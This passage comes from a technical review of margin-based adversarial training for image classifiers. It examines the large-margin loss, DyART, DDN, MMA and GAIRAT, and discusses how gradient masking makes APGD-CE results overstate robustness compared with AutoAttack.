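The starting point is a loss from Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*. Let R be the first-order estimate of an image's distance to the boundary with one wrong class. R is negative if the model gives that class a higher score than the true one. The loss is

max(0, r₀ − R),

where r₀ is the target margin. If r₀ is 0.05, an image with R = 0.02 costs 0.03, an image with R = 0.06 costs nothing, and a misclassified image with R = −0.01 costs 0.06. The method takes the sum or the maximum of these costs over the wrong classes. The total loss is cross-entropy plus λ times this margin loss, so λ sets how much the margins count.

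The method treats the denominator of R as a constant when it updates the parameters. On MNIST, Elsayed and colleagues found that this shortcut gave about the same accuracy as the full derivative and used much less memory. They don't say whether robustness differed. Training with the shortcut took 20% to 60% longer than training with cross-entropy alone, whereas a DyART step takes about 25 times as long as an ordinary step.

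For an image whose estimate is below r₀, the shortcut increases R along the direction

∇θ φ(x) / ‖∇ₓ φ(x)‖_q.

This is the margin-gradient formula from the previous section, but evaluated at the original input instead of the nearest boundary point. It therefore keeps the false reward for larger scores. Because the method recalculates the denominator at every step, the image stays below the target and the next step rewards larger scores again. Only other parts of the training, such as a penalty on large weights, limit how large the scores grow.

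The original evidence that the loss makes networks robust came from weak attacks. Elsayed and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step, and an iterated version of it. On ImageNet, the single-step attack with a budget of 0.1 left even an ordinary network with 33% accuracy, so it is too weak for the large-margin network's 44% to show robustness.

### The variants and their tuning

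Brooks and colleagues trained VGG-16, a fairly small convolutional network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept 5,000 for validation. They measured robustness in the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255. To save computation, they applied the large-margin loss only to the wrong class with the highest score. They also applied it only to the input. The original method can enlarge margins in hidden layers too, and it did better against attacks on MNIST when it included them.

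They then added four parts of DyART:

- **Burn-in:** the network trains on cross-entropy alone for several epochs before the margin loss starts.
- **Exponential loss:** DyART's cost function replaces the large-margin loss. It ignores misclassified images and gives smaller margins more weight.
- **FAB:** the distance found by FAB replaces the first-order estimate. The search considers only the boundary with the highest-scoring wrong class.
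- **Soft boundary:** FAB searches for DyART's smoothed boundary instead of the true one.

Brooks and colleagues trained the last network with DyART itself, including its closed-form margin gradient. They left out the weight averaging and extra generated images that DyART's designers had used.

Brooks and colleagues did not tune the variants equally. For the plain large-margin loss, they searched three learning rates, three batch sizes and four values of λ from 10 to 25. The best λ was 25, the top of the range, so a larger one might have done better. For the additions, they kept the plain loss's λ and batch size and varied only the learning rate, except that they also tested the exponential loss with DyART's λ of 1,000. For DyART, they kept the published settings of the margin loss, tried combinations of three learning rates and five batch sizes in short runs, and trained the ten best in full.

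They reported two networks from each search, one with the best accuracy on unaltered images and one with the best accuracy under APGD-CE. The table shows the second kind.

| Training method | APGD-CE | AutoAttack | Unaltered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0% | 0% | 89.24% |
| Large-margin loss | 14.29% | 0% | 87.35% |
| With burn-in | 27.64% | 0% | 86.44% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 25 | 26.78% | 0% | 85.15% |
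| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 1,000 | 49.26% | 0.13% | 83.60% |
| With FAB | 5.40% | 0% | 85.24% |
| With FAB and soft boundary | 25.70% | 0% | 85.26% |
| DyART | 33.52% | 33.24% | 72.81% |

Brooks and colleagues concluded that burn-in and giving small margins more weight both help, that an accurate margin gradient helps greatly, and that a more accurate margin estimate does not necessarily help. They expect better gradient calculations to be more useful in future than better margin estimates.

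### Robustness that disappears under AutoAttack

The first three conclusions depend on the APGD-CE column. AutoAttack includes APGD-CE, so robust accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than under APGD-CE alone. The two figures differ by only 0.28 points for DyART, but by 49 points for the exponential loss with λ = 1,000. In the second case, AutoAttack's other attacks succeeded within the perturbation budget on almost every image where APGD-CE had failed, so the 49.26% under APGD-CE mostly measures how often that attack fails.

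A companion network from the same search, also a VGG-16, had 87.51% accuracy on unaltered images, 47.38% under APGD-CE, and 0% under AutoAttack. The first two figures alone would put it fairly close to the average robust model on RobustBench.

Large scores are a likely cause, because the large-margin loss rewards them and they make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. AutoAttack's targeted version of APGD avoids the problem because its loss divides the gap between two scores by another gap between scores, which cancels any common factor. FAB doesn't depend on the scale of the scores either. A similar failure occurred with a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019, which was trained with another method designed to enlarge margins. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective until they divided the network's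 scores by a constant.

This explanation would also account for the effect of λ. Raising λ from 25 to 1,000 makes the push towards larger scores 40 times stronger relative to cross-entropy, and accuracy rose by 22 points under APGD-CE but barely rose under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues don't report how large the scores were or which of AutoAttack's attacks succeeded. Dividing each network's scores by a constant and rerunning APGD-CE would test the explanation with little computation.

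The selection procedure may have made the problem worse. Brooks and colleagues used PGD to decide when to stop training and APGD-CE to choose between settings. If one network had 20% robust accuracy under every attack, and another had 27% under APGD-CE but 0% under AutoAttack, this procedure would pick the second. Xu and colleagues also used PGD to decide when to stop training, but their PGD used the gap between scores as its loss, which is less likely to give a vanishing gradient.

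The fall from 14.29% with the first-order estimate to 5.40% with FAB therefore doesn't show that FAB made the network less robust, because its gradients may only be less masked. AutoAttack can't show which network is more robust at this budget, because both score zero. A network whose margins are all 1/255 and one whose margins are all 6/255 would both have a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255. The study doesn't report robust accuracy at smaller budgets or the average distance found by a minimum-norm attack, either of which could show whether any of the changes enlarged the margins.

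### What the exponential loss contributed

Brooks and colleagues credit the exponential loss with a gain of 34.97 points under APGD-CE over the plain large-margin loss. Their own table splits this gain into three parts:

| Change | Effect on accuracy under APGD-CE |
|---|---|
| Add burn-in | +13.35 points |
| Switch to the exponential loss, with λ still at 25 | −0.86 points |
| Raise λ from 25 to 1,000 | +22.48 points |

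Switching the loss function alone did not help. This is unsurprising if the variant used DyART's settings, because the exponential loss then pushes on every margin below the threshold with a strength between 0.83 and 1, while the large-margin loss pushes with a strength of exactly 1. The two losses differ more in which images they include than in how they rank them. Brooks and colleagues didn't try the large-margin loss with λ = 1,000, which would have separated the effect of the weight from that of the exponential.

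Xu and colleagues had already tested DyART's extra weight on small margins, measuring robustness with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.78% with no extra weight (α = 0), 54.69% at their usual setting (α = 3), and 53.93% at α = 8. The extra weight slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images and at the smallest budget, and slightly reduced it at the largest. These results give no reason to think the extra weight is a major source of robustness at the standard budget.

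### What changed when FAB replaced the first-order estimate

The large-margin loss applies an equally strong push to every image whose margin is below the target, whether that margin is 0.01 or 0.04. If the target is 0.06, the first-order estimate is 0.02 and FAB finds 0.03, the push is equally strong with either estimate. Its strength changes only if the two estimates lie on opposite sides of the target. Replacing the estimator therefore affects training mainly by changing the direction of the push, which depends on how the code differentiates FAB's distance with respect to the network's parameters.

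Brooks and colleagues don't explain how they did this, and the options lead to very different training methods:

- If the code treats the boundary point as fixed, the distance no longer depends on the parameters. Its gradient is zero, and the network trains on cross-entropy alone.
- If the code differentiates through every FAB iteration, it needs costly second derivatives, because each iteration uses an input gradient.
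- If the code differentiates only the last projection of the original input, and holds the boundary point and the input gradient there constant, it reproduces the margin-gradient formula that DyART uses.

The first option would explain why the FAB variant performed close to the ordinary network, but not why the soft-boundary variant reached 25.70% under APGD-CE. Under the third option, the soft-boundary variant would be very similar to DyART, though with a much smaller λ. We can't tell from this experiment whether accurate distances help without accurate gradients unless we know which gradients it used.

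It is also unclear which other parts the FAB variants contained. Brooks and colleagues describe adding the parts progressively, which suggests that the FAB variants kept the burn-in and the exponential loss. But they also describe adding each part individually, and their labels for the FAB variants include neither of those two parts. This affects which baseline is right for the soft-boundary variant. Its 25.70% is 11 points above the plain large-margin loss, but one point below the variant with burn-in and the exponential loss at the same λ. The plain FAB variant is lower than both of those baselines.

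The study also doesn't measure how accurate its margins were. It doesn't give the number of FAB iterations, and the search covered only the boundary with the highest-scoring wrong class, which isn't always the nearest. FAB is probably still more accurate than a single linearisation, but the study didn't measure by how much. The soft boundary makes the estimate less accurate, yet that variant scored 20 points higher under APGD-CE, which is another sign that these scores don't track margin accuracy.

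### Why DyART succeeded

DyART's 33.24% under AutoAttack is the one clear sign of robustness in the experiment. Brooks and colleagues only "suspect" in their discussion that more accurate margin gradients explain this result, but they present the explanation as a finding in their conclusion. The previous section gives good reasons to think the gradient matters, but this experiment doesn't isolate its effect because DyART differs from the soft-boundary variant in several other ways. Its λ is 40 times larger, it discards boundary points that fail an optimality check, and it had its own search for a learning rate and batch size.

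The other DyART network from the same search had 84.89% accuracy on unaltered images and 18.77% under APGD-CE, but only 0.01% under AutoAttack. Both networks used the same margin loss and gradient formula. The search varied only the learning rate and batch size, and that was apparently enough to remove nearly all the robustness, even with an accurate gradient formula.

DyART was already known to be sensitive to its settings. Xu and colleagues found that a low learning rate during burn-in sometimes makes accuracy on unaltered images collapse. The failed VGG-16 network kept that accuracy, so it must have failed for a different reason. They also found that networks with batch normalisation need gradient clipping, a cap on the size of each update, to train stably. Brooks and colleagues used batch normalisation throughout but don't mention clipping.

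Accurate margins and accurate gradients are also less distinct than the conclusion suggests. DyART's gradient formula works only at a boundary point, so it needs a search such as FAB, and finding that point also improves the margin estimate. To test the two separately, one could apply the same gradient formula to boundary points of different quality, with the loss, λ and learning rate fixed. That test would show how close the search has to come to the nearest boundary point, which the current experiment can't show.

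The study also includes no VGG-16 trained with PGD, the standard form of adversarial training, so it is impossible to tell whether the longer search gained anything over a method that needs less computation. DyART's robustness came with a 16-point drop in accuracy on unaltered images, relative to the ordinary network.

### Random variation and the choice of networks

Brooks and colleagues report one result for each network and don't mention repeating any run with a different random seed. Small differences, such as the 0.86 points between the two losses at λ = 25, therefore mean little. Some larger differences are also doubtful, because differences within one variant are as large as many of those between variants. The two networks selected from the burn-in search scored 13.30% and 27.64% under APGD-CE, and the two from the soft-boundary search scored 2.80% and 25.70%. The AutoAttack gap between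 DyART's best network and all the others is much harder to attribute to chance.

Their description of how they chose the networks is also inconsistent. The text says that they used validation data, but the table's caption suggests test data. The figures for the plain large-margin loss fit the caption better:

| Network selected for | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on unaltered images | 88.64% | 87.62% |
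| Best accuracy under APGD-CE | 88.70% | 87.35% |

Going by validation accuracy, the second network should have won both comparisons. Selecting on test data inflates results somewhat, but with 10,000 test images the sampling error of each figure is at most about half a percentage point, so the inflation is far too small to explain DyART's lead.

### What the result supports, and later evidence

In this experiment, the large-margin loss, as Brooks and colleagues implemented it, did not make VGG-16 robust at 8/255, and replacing its first-order estimate with FAB's distance did not fix this. At least one DyART network was robust under the same test. These results are useful evidence that inserting a better attack into an existing loss is not enough, but weak evidence about whether accurate margins help a method that already uses them correctly.

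The closest follow-up comes from the same group. *Margin-based regularization for deep neural networks* (Brooks, 2025), a master's dissertation, likewise reports that on CIFAR-10 more precise margins gave no benefit, while the margin gradient gave a substantial one. It also adapts the large-margin loss and DyART to constrained margins, a variant of the margin that correlates better with performance on new data. Maximising constrained margins improved neither accuracy on new data nor robustness, so a quantity that predicts good performance in trained networks may be a poor training target.

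The dissertation shares methods, a dataset and an author with the paper, so it isn't an independent replication. No other group appears to have published one.

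## Whole training methods built on minimal perturbations, compared with fixed budgets

Several groups have built complete training methods around minimum-norm attacks. Early ones beat fixed-budget training by ten points or more, but the baselines were poorly matched. Xu and colleagues later trained all the methods they compared on the same architecture and tested them with AutoAttack. In that comparison, DyART's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 1.5 points above that of ordinary adversarial training and 0.4 points above that of TRADES, a stronger fixed-budget method. Among models trained with millions of generated images, a fixed-budget model is about three points ahead of DyART.

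### Training on DeepFool and DDN examples

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in 2015. They took four trained networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, and trained each one further, once on DeepFool's perturbed images and once on images from the single-step fast gradient sign method. A single extra epoch on DeepFool's images made the networks significantly more robust. They suspected that the fast gradient sign images helped less because their perturbations were much larger than necessary. They also showed that measuring robustness with the single-step attack exaggerated the benefit of training on its images. Both attacks are weak by later standards, and PGD training did not yet exist as a baseline.

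DDN, the attack that shrinks or enlarges a sphere around the original image, made more accurate searches practical during training. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 100 iterations of DDN found an average ℓ2 distance of 0.150, compared with 0.154 for about 36,000 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran 100 iterations of DDN at every adversarial training step. They scaled down any perturbation larger than 1 on CIFAR-10 or 2.4 on MNIST to that limit, then trained the network on the perturbed images alone. To save time on CIFAR-10, they first trained on unaltered images for 200 epochs and used DDN's images only for the final 30.

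This procedure gives each image its own budget. With a cap of 1, an image with an estimated margin of 0.3 gets a perturbation of size 0.3, and an image with an estimated margin of 1.4 gets a perturbation of size 1. If the network already misclassifies an image, DDN shrinks the sphere by 5% at every iteration, so after 100 iterations the perturbation has a size of only about 0.006.

Rony and colleagues compared their networks with PGD-trained models that they downloaded from Mądry's laboratory. They counted an image as robust only if DDN, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack all failed within the budget.

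| Test | DDN training | Downloaded PGD model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered images | 89.0% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 67.6% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 1 | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| MNIST, unaltered images | 99.01% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 budget 1.5 | 87.2% | 67.3% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 budget 2 | 74.8% | 38.6% |

These gaps are large, but the two CIFAR-10 networks have different architectures, and the paper doesn't say which norm the downloaded models were trained in. It was probably ℓ∞, which Mądry and colleagues used for their main models. If so, the test measured one network in the norm it was trained for and the other in a different norm.

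The DDN network's 11-point lead might have disappeared against a better-matched baseline. Mądry's laboratory later released a CIFAR-10 model adversarially trained in the ℓ2 norm. Scionis and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack on 1,000 images and measured a robust accuracy of 70.3% at a budget of 0.5, slightly above the DDN network's 67.6%. The lead is therefore poor evidence for minimal perturbations, but this result doesn't show that fixed budgets are better, because the architectures and test images may differ.

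### Boundary projection and SuperDeepFool

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) introduced an ℓ2 attack called boundary projection. The attack first follows the gradient until the network misclassifies the image. It then reduces the distance to the original image while moving at right angles to the gradient to stay close to the boundary. If it crosses back to the correctly classified side, it steps outwards along the gradient again.

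The networks were trained on examples from 20 iterations of either boundary projection or DDN, with the same architecture and procedure for both. At the end of each epoch, the network was frozen and used to generate new perturbed images for the next one. The appendix also includes tests of a PGD-trained version of each network. The table shows the average ℓ2 distance found by 100 iterations of boundary projection, and the share of images on which the attack succeeded within a fixed budget.

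| Training images | CIFAR-10, average distance | CIFAR-10, fooled within 0.7 | MNIST, average distance | MNIST, fooled within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.30 | 97% | 1.37 | 91% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.24 | 99% | 1.58 | 73% |
| DDN | 0.68 | 58% | 2.27 | 34% |
| Boundary projection | 0.69 | 59% | 2.73 | 26% |
| PGD | 0.88 | 43% | 2.00 | 51% |

PGD training did best on CIFAR-10, and both minimum-norm methods beat it on MNIST. The comparison with PGD is imprecise because Zhang and colleagues don't report its norm or budget. Their tables also cover only images that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and don't include the retrained networks' accuracy on unaltered images. A network could therefore have a large average distance partly because it misclassifies the harder images, which are then left out of the average.

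The comparison between DDN and boundary projection is more informative, because only the attack changes. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with 20 iterations each, DDN gave an average distance of 0.63 and boundary projection gave 0.49. Boundary projection was therefore closer to the boundary at the start of training, yet the two resulting networks were about equally robust. By the end of training, the attacks had also become about equally accurate, with average distances of 0.77 and 0.75 on the DDN-trained network.

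On MNIST, training with boundary projection produced a more robust network than training with DDN. On the DDN-trained network, 20 iterations of DDN found a misclassified point for only 29% of images, while boundary projection found one for 99%. The better result may therefore come from finding a misclassified point for more images, rather than from measuring the distance to the boundary more precisely.

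Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) continued this line of work in *SuperDeepFool*, which generalises DeepFool into a family of more accurate ℓ2 attacks that still need little computation. They report that training on these attacks gives state-of-the-art robustness to minimal ℓ2 perturbations. This claim concerns only ℓ2 distances, so it doesn't imply a lead in the ℓ∞ tests that most of the literature uses.

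### MMA against PGD training and TRADES

MMA trains on approximate boundary points that it finds with PGD and a line search. In the final version, two thirds of a correctly classified image's loss comes from the boundary point and one third from the unaltered image. Once the estimated margin passes the threshold, only the part from the unaltered image remains. A misclassified image contributes its ordinary loss at full weight.

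Ding and colleagues tested 32 CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ norm. They attacked each one with ten PGD runs from random starting points and with the perturbations PGD had found for the other 31 networks. An image counted as robust only if all 320 attacks failed. One baseline was a downloaded TRADES model. TRADES uses a fixed budget, but its loss combines a term for accuracy on unaltered images with a term that penalises changes in the network's predictions within the budget.

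| Training method | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| PGD, budget 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| MMA, threshold 12/255 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% | 1.43% |
| MMA, threshold 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
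| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

At 8/255, MMA with the larger threshold is only 0.7 points ahead of PGD training, but at 16/255 it leads by 6.6 points, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. PGD training with a budget of 16/255 does even better at that size, but it loses about 16 points on unaltered images. MMA is also less sensitive to its main setting. Raising the threshold from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about four points, and raising it beyond the margins the network can reach has no further effect.

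TRADES is more accurate than MMA at every budget in the table up to 12/255, with a lead of 5.7 percentage points at 8/255. MMA leads slightly at larger budgets. TRADES also has the higher average accuracy over unaltered images and eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255, at 30.46% compared with 29.39% for MMA. PGD training at 8/255 averages 27.27%. Ding and colleagues point out that the ideas behind TRADES and MMA could be combined.

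MMA's small lead over PGD training also depends on the attacks used. The MMA paper checked for gradient masking by running a gradient-free attack on 100 test images, and the attack found nothing that PGD had missed. But when Croce and Hein later ran targeted FAB on an MMA network, robust accuracy fell to 42.47%. Xu and colleagues retrained both methods and compared them using AutoAttack, and MMA was nine points behind PGD training.

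### DyART on CIFAR-10

Xu and colleagues compared DyART with MMA and several fixed-budget methods on WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers. All the methods used the same number of epochs, averaged the network's weights over training, and stopped early to limit robust overfitting. PGD training and TRADES used a budget of 8/255, and MMA used a threshold of 32/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack and includes two more DyART versions from the paper's appendix.

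| Training method | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 74.24% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% |
| DyART, threshold 16/255 | 85.55% | 79.21% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |
| DyART, threshold 20/255 | 84.51% | 78.26% | 70.65% | 54.24% | 37.28% | 22.95% |
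| DyART, threshold 32/255 | 81.52% | 75.58% | 68.03% | 53.50% | 38.41% | 26.30% |

The main version of DyART has a threshold of 16/255. It has the highest robust accuracy up to 8/255, but TRADES overtakes it at 12/255 and 16/255. Raising the threshold to 20/255 reverses the order at these larger budgets. That version also beats TRADES by 1.6 points on unaltered images and nearly ties with it at 4/255 and 8/255. The version with the largest threshold leads TRADES by 4.7 points at 16/255, but it is behind at 8/255 and below. (The versions also differ in how strongly they favour small margins and in the weight of the margin loss.)

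DyART's lead over PGD training at 8/255 is fairly secure, because all 12 DyART settings that Xu and colleagues list for this network beat PGD training. Only six of them beat TRADES, so that lead is much less secure. The 12 results range from 53.50% to 54.82%, a wider spread than the 0.4-point difference between the main version and TRADES. Xu and colleagues report only one setting for each baseline, and some baselines might also have improved with more tuning.

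A second set of experiments replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which rescales each image's values without using the rest of the batch. At 8/255, PGD training then reached 46.27%, TRADES 49.29% and DyART 50.03%. The ranking was the same as before, but PGD training scored nearly seven points lower. The networks also trained for half as many epochs, which may explain some or all of the drop. These ordinary changes to training had a larger effect than switching from a fixed-budget method to DyART.

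### DyART on Tiny-ImageNet

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Xu and colleagues used a smaller network, ResNet-18. They compared DyART with PGD training, with TRADES, and with MART, a fixed-budget method that treats misclassified and correctly classified images differently.

| Training method | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.09% | 38.82% | 30.18% | 16.46% | 7.74% | 3.05% |
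| TRADES | 46.68% | 37.84% | 29.85% | 16.76% | 8.97% | 4.43% |
| MART | 45.51% | 36.68% | 29.15% | 17.79% | 9.91% | 5.31% |
| DyART | 49.71% | 39.30% | 30.69% | 18.02% | 10.08% | 5.65% |

DyART is ahead in every column, which no method achieved on CIFAR-10. It matches MART's robustness at large budgets and is four points more accurate on unaltered images. However, its lead over the best baseline at any one budget is between 0.2 and 0.5 points.

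DyART's results depend on its settings here too. The paper lists 12 versions of DyART for this network, with robust accuracies between 16.55% and 18.05% at 8/255. All 12 beat PGD training at that budget, but only five beat MART. With group normalisation, DyART again leads at most budgets, but at 16/255 MART reaches 6.10% and DyART 5.41%.

### Why one budget can undervalue larger margins

A test at 8/255 only shows whether each margin is above or below 8/255. Suppose one network has a margin of 9/255 on each of four images, while another has margins of 7/255, 16/255, 16/255 and 16/255. At 8/255, the first network's robust accuracy is 100% and the second's is 75%. But the second network's average margin is 13.75/255, compared with 9/255 for the first, and at a budget of 10/255 its robust accuracy is still 75% while the first's drops to zero.

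Training with a budget of 8/255 suits a test at 8/255, because both cover the same perturbations. MMA and DyART also reward increasing a margin from 9/255 to 12/255, which doesn't change the result of such a test. Judging these methods at one budget could therefore hide a real improvement, which is a reason to plot robust accuracy across all budgets. The area under that curve equals the average margin if misclassified images are given a margin of zero.

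The CIFAR-10 results from Xu and colleagues allow a rough check. Joining the published points with straight lines gives the average margin up to 16/255, with larger margins counted as 16/255:

| Training method | Approximate average margin |
|---|---|
| MMA | 7.34/255 |
| PGD training | 8.34/255 |
| TRADES | 8.57/255 |
| DyART, main version | 8.62/255 |

By this measure, DyART's margins are about 3% larger than those from PGD training and less than 1% larger than those from TRADES. MMA comes last of the four, so the choice of budget doesn't explain its poor result. All 12 of DyART's settings fall between 8.57/255 and 8.67/255. Changing the threshold mostly shifts robustness between perturbation sizes and has little effect on the total, at least up to 16/255. The cap hides some of the benefit of the largest threshold, because 26% of the images in that version have margins above the cap.

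The comparison at large budgets is also uneven. DyART's versions with higher thresholds were trained for larger margins, while TRADES was trained only for 8/255. A fair test at 16/255 would also include fixed-budget methods trained with larger budgets. In the earlier experiments by Ding and colleagues, raising PGD's training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 nearly doubled its robust accuracy at 16/255 but greatly reduced its accuracy on unaltered images.

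### DyART with generated data

Adding artificial training images has a much larger effect than any of these changes of method. When Xu and colleagues trained DyART with ten million images generated by a diffusion model, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 54.69% to 63.89%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 85.55% to 93.69%.

DyART's natural comparison is with the models that Wang and colleagues trained with a fixed budget and published in 2023 along with the generated images. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested one of these models and DyART on the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They list DyART's network only as "Xu", but they cite the DyART paper, and the network's robust accuracy of 64.8% is close to the 63.89% that its designers reported. Wang's model reached 67.8%, three points higher.

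This gap has several possible causes besides the training method:

- **Training length:** DyART trained for 1,200 epochs with batches of 1,024 images. Earlier work with generated data used more epochs and sometimes larger batches.
- **Learning rate:** DyART started at 0.1, while the earlier work started as high as 0.4.
- **Tuning:** limited computing resources kept Xu and colleagues from tuning DyART for the larger dataset.
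- **Architecture and data:** the benchmark doesn't specify the size of Wang's network or how many generated images it trained on.

DyART might therefore catch up with longer training, although each of its steps takes about twice as long as a PGD or TRADES step. For now, the best published fixed-budget model in this pair is ahead, but no experiment has compared the two methods using the same data, network and training length.

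Both scores are well below that of the best model in Bunzel's 2026 count, which reaches 75.28%, about 11 points above DyART with generated data. The results from 2018 to 2020, when MMA and TRADES scored around 50%, are now mainly of historical interest.

### The 2026 ranking over all budgets

Scionis and colleagues also ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by their entire robustness curves, using the largest of their attack ensembles. For each image, they took the greatest distance among the 20 models. A model's score is its average distance as a percentage of the average of these greatest distances. The table shows the six highest-scoring models in the ℓ∞ norm. Apart from DyART, these models come from groups led by Gowal, Cui, Wang, Pang and Rebuffi.

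| Model | Score over all budgets | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal | 87.7% | 66.5% |
| Cui | 83.8% | 67.8% |
| Wang | 83.7% | 67.8% |
| Pang | 81.7% | 62.5% |
| DyART | 79.5% | 64.8% |
| Rebuffi | 78.0% | 61.9% |

DyART ranks fourth at 8/255 but fifth over all budgets, behind Pang's model. If testing at a single budget undervalued DyART, its rank should have risen when all budgets were counted. DyART correctly classifies 93.69% of unaltered images and 89.08% under attack at 2/255, so other models can't beat it by much at small budgets. Pang's model is therefore probably ahead at large ones. This seems to conflict with the benchmark's statement that only one pair of models, on ImageNet, changes order beyond the usual ℓ∞ budget.

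The DyART network in this ranking used a threshold of 16/255, so a version with a higher threshold might have kept more robustness at large budgets. The models also differ in size and training data, so the ranking can't establish which training method is better. It does show that fixed-budget training can produce a larger average margin than that of the best published DyART network.

DyART's advantage doesn't extend to other norms either. It ranks 11th of 20 in both the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, where models trained in those norms do better. The top ℓ2 model scores 82.0% over all ℓ2 budgets, compared with 74.2% for the runner-up. It comes from a method by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli that tries to reduce excessive margins. They argue that adversarial training pushes the boundary unnecessarily far in some directions, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A method can evidently produce large margins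 on test images without trying to maximise them during training.

### Why these comparisons don't isolate margin accuracy

Even a clear win for DyART would not show that its margin estimates were the reason. It differs from the fixed-budget methods in several other ways:

| | PGD training | TRADES | DyART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed images | High loss within 8/255 | Large change in predictions within 8/255 | Near the soft boundary, within the threshold |
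| Separate loss on unaltered images | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misclassified images | Perturbed | Perturbed | Not perturbed |

PGD training doesn't estimate margins, so comparing it with DyART tests a change in the whole training objective, not the effect of a more accurate margin estimate. Some of DyART's lead could come from its separate loss on unaltered images, which TRADES also has, or from its treatment of misclassified images. DyART also uses about twice as much computation per step, and Xu and colleagues did not give the baselines extra computation to match.

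The comparison between MMA and DyART is more relevant to the question, because both methods search for boundary points. DyART has a large lead of 10.7 points at 8/255. Its other experiments suggest that this lead is unlikely to be explained by MMA's threshold of 32/255 or by MMA giving small margins no extra priority. DyART still reached 53.50% with the same threshold and 54.78% without the extra priority, both far above MMA's 44.02%.

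The gap could still come from the search for boundary points, the amount of smoothing, the division by the gradient's norm, the loss at the boundary, or some combination of these. The search would be easy to test separately, because MMA's algorithm works with any attack that returns a small successful perturbation, and Ding and colleagues suggest DDN as one option. Running MMA once each with its own search, DDN and FAB, while keeping everything else fixed, would show how much of the gap comes from better boundary points.

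## Training and screening with cheap substitutes for the margin

MMA and DyART search for a boundary point for each training image whose margin they try to increase. To save computation, other methods skip this search and score each image with a quantity that adversarial training already computes. They use the score to decide how heavily to weight the image or how strongly to attack it. The best-known of these methods, GAIRAT, is much less robust under AutoAttack than ordinary adversarial training. However, similar scores work well for identifying the vulnerable inputs of a network that is already robust.

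A score can rank inputs correctly by margin without measuring distance. Suppose three images have margins of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and scores of 1, 5 and 6. The scores put the images in the right order, so a method that gives the most weight to the most vulnerable image could use them. But a method like MMA needs a perturbation size and a boundary point at which to calculate the margin gradient, and the scores provide neither.

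### Counting attack steps

In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) rank images by how many PGD steps they survive. They argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every perturbed image, so training should concentrate on images near the boundary. They also found that more images resist the attack as training goes on, and they think these easy images crowd out the vulnerable ones and cause robust overfitting.

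For each image, GAIRAT runs K steps of PGD and counts the steps, κ, for which the network still predicts the right class. It trains on the final perturbed image and multiplies that image's loss by

w = ½[1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))],

rescaled so that the weights average 1 within a batch. The setting λ controls how unequal the weights are, and a very large λ gives ordinary adversarial training. With λ = 0 and K = 10, the weight before rescaling is 0.98 for κ = 3, 0.5 for κ = 5 and 0.00005 for κ = 10. Training therefore almost ignores images that survive all ten steps. All weights are equal during an initial burn-in period, when the boundary is still too crude for κ to mean much.

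Step count and distance can order two inputs differently. For example, suppose inputs A and B each have a single value, the step size is 2/255 and the budget is 8/255. A's only boundary point is 5/255 to the right. PGD moves right and crosses it on the third step, so κ is 3. B has a boundary point 3/255 to the left, but its loss at first rises to the right, where there is no boundary within the budget. PGD moves right, stops at 8/255 and never succeeds, so κ is 10. B gets almost no weight, even though it is closer to the boundary than A. Counting whole steps also hides smaller differences, since margins of 4.5/255 and 5.5/255 both give κ = 3.

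*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a real image like B. PGD's loss stopped rising at about step 14, and the attack still hadn't fooled the network after 50 steps. A version of PGD with momentum and a line search for the step size fooled the network at step 15.

### Changing the attack for each image

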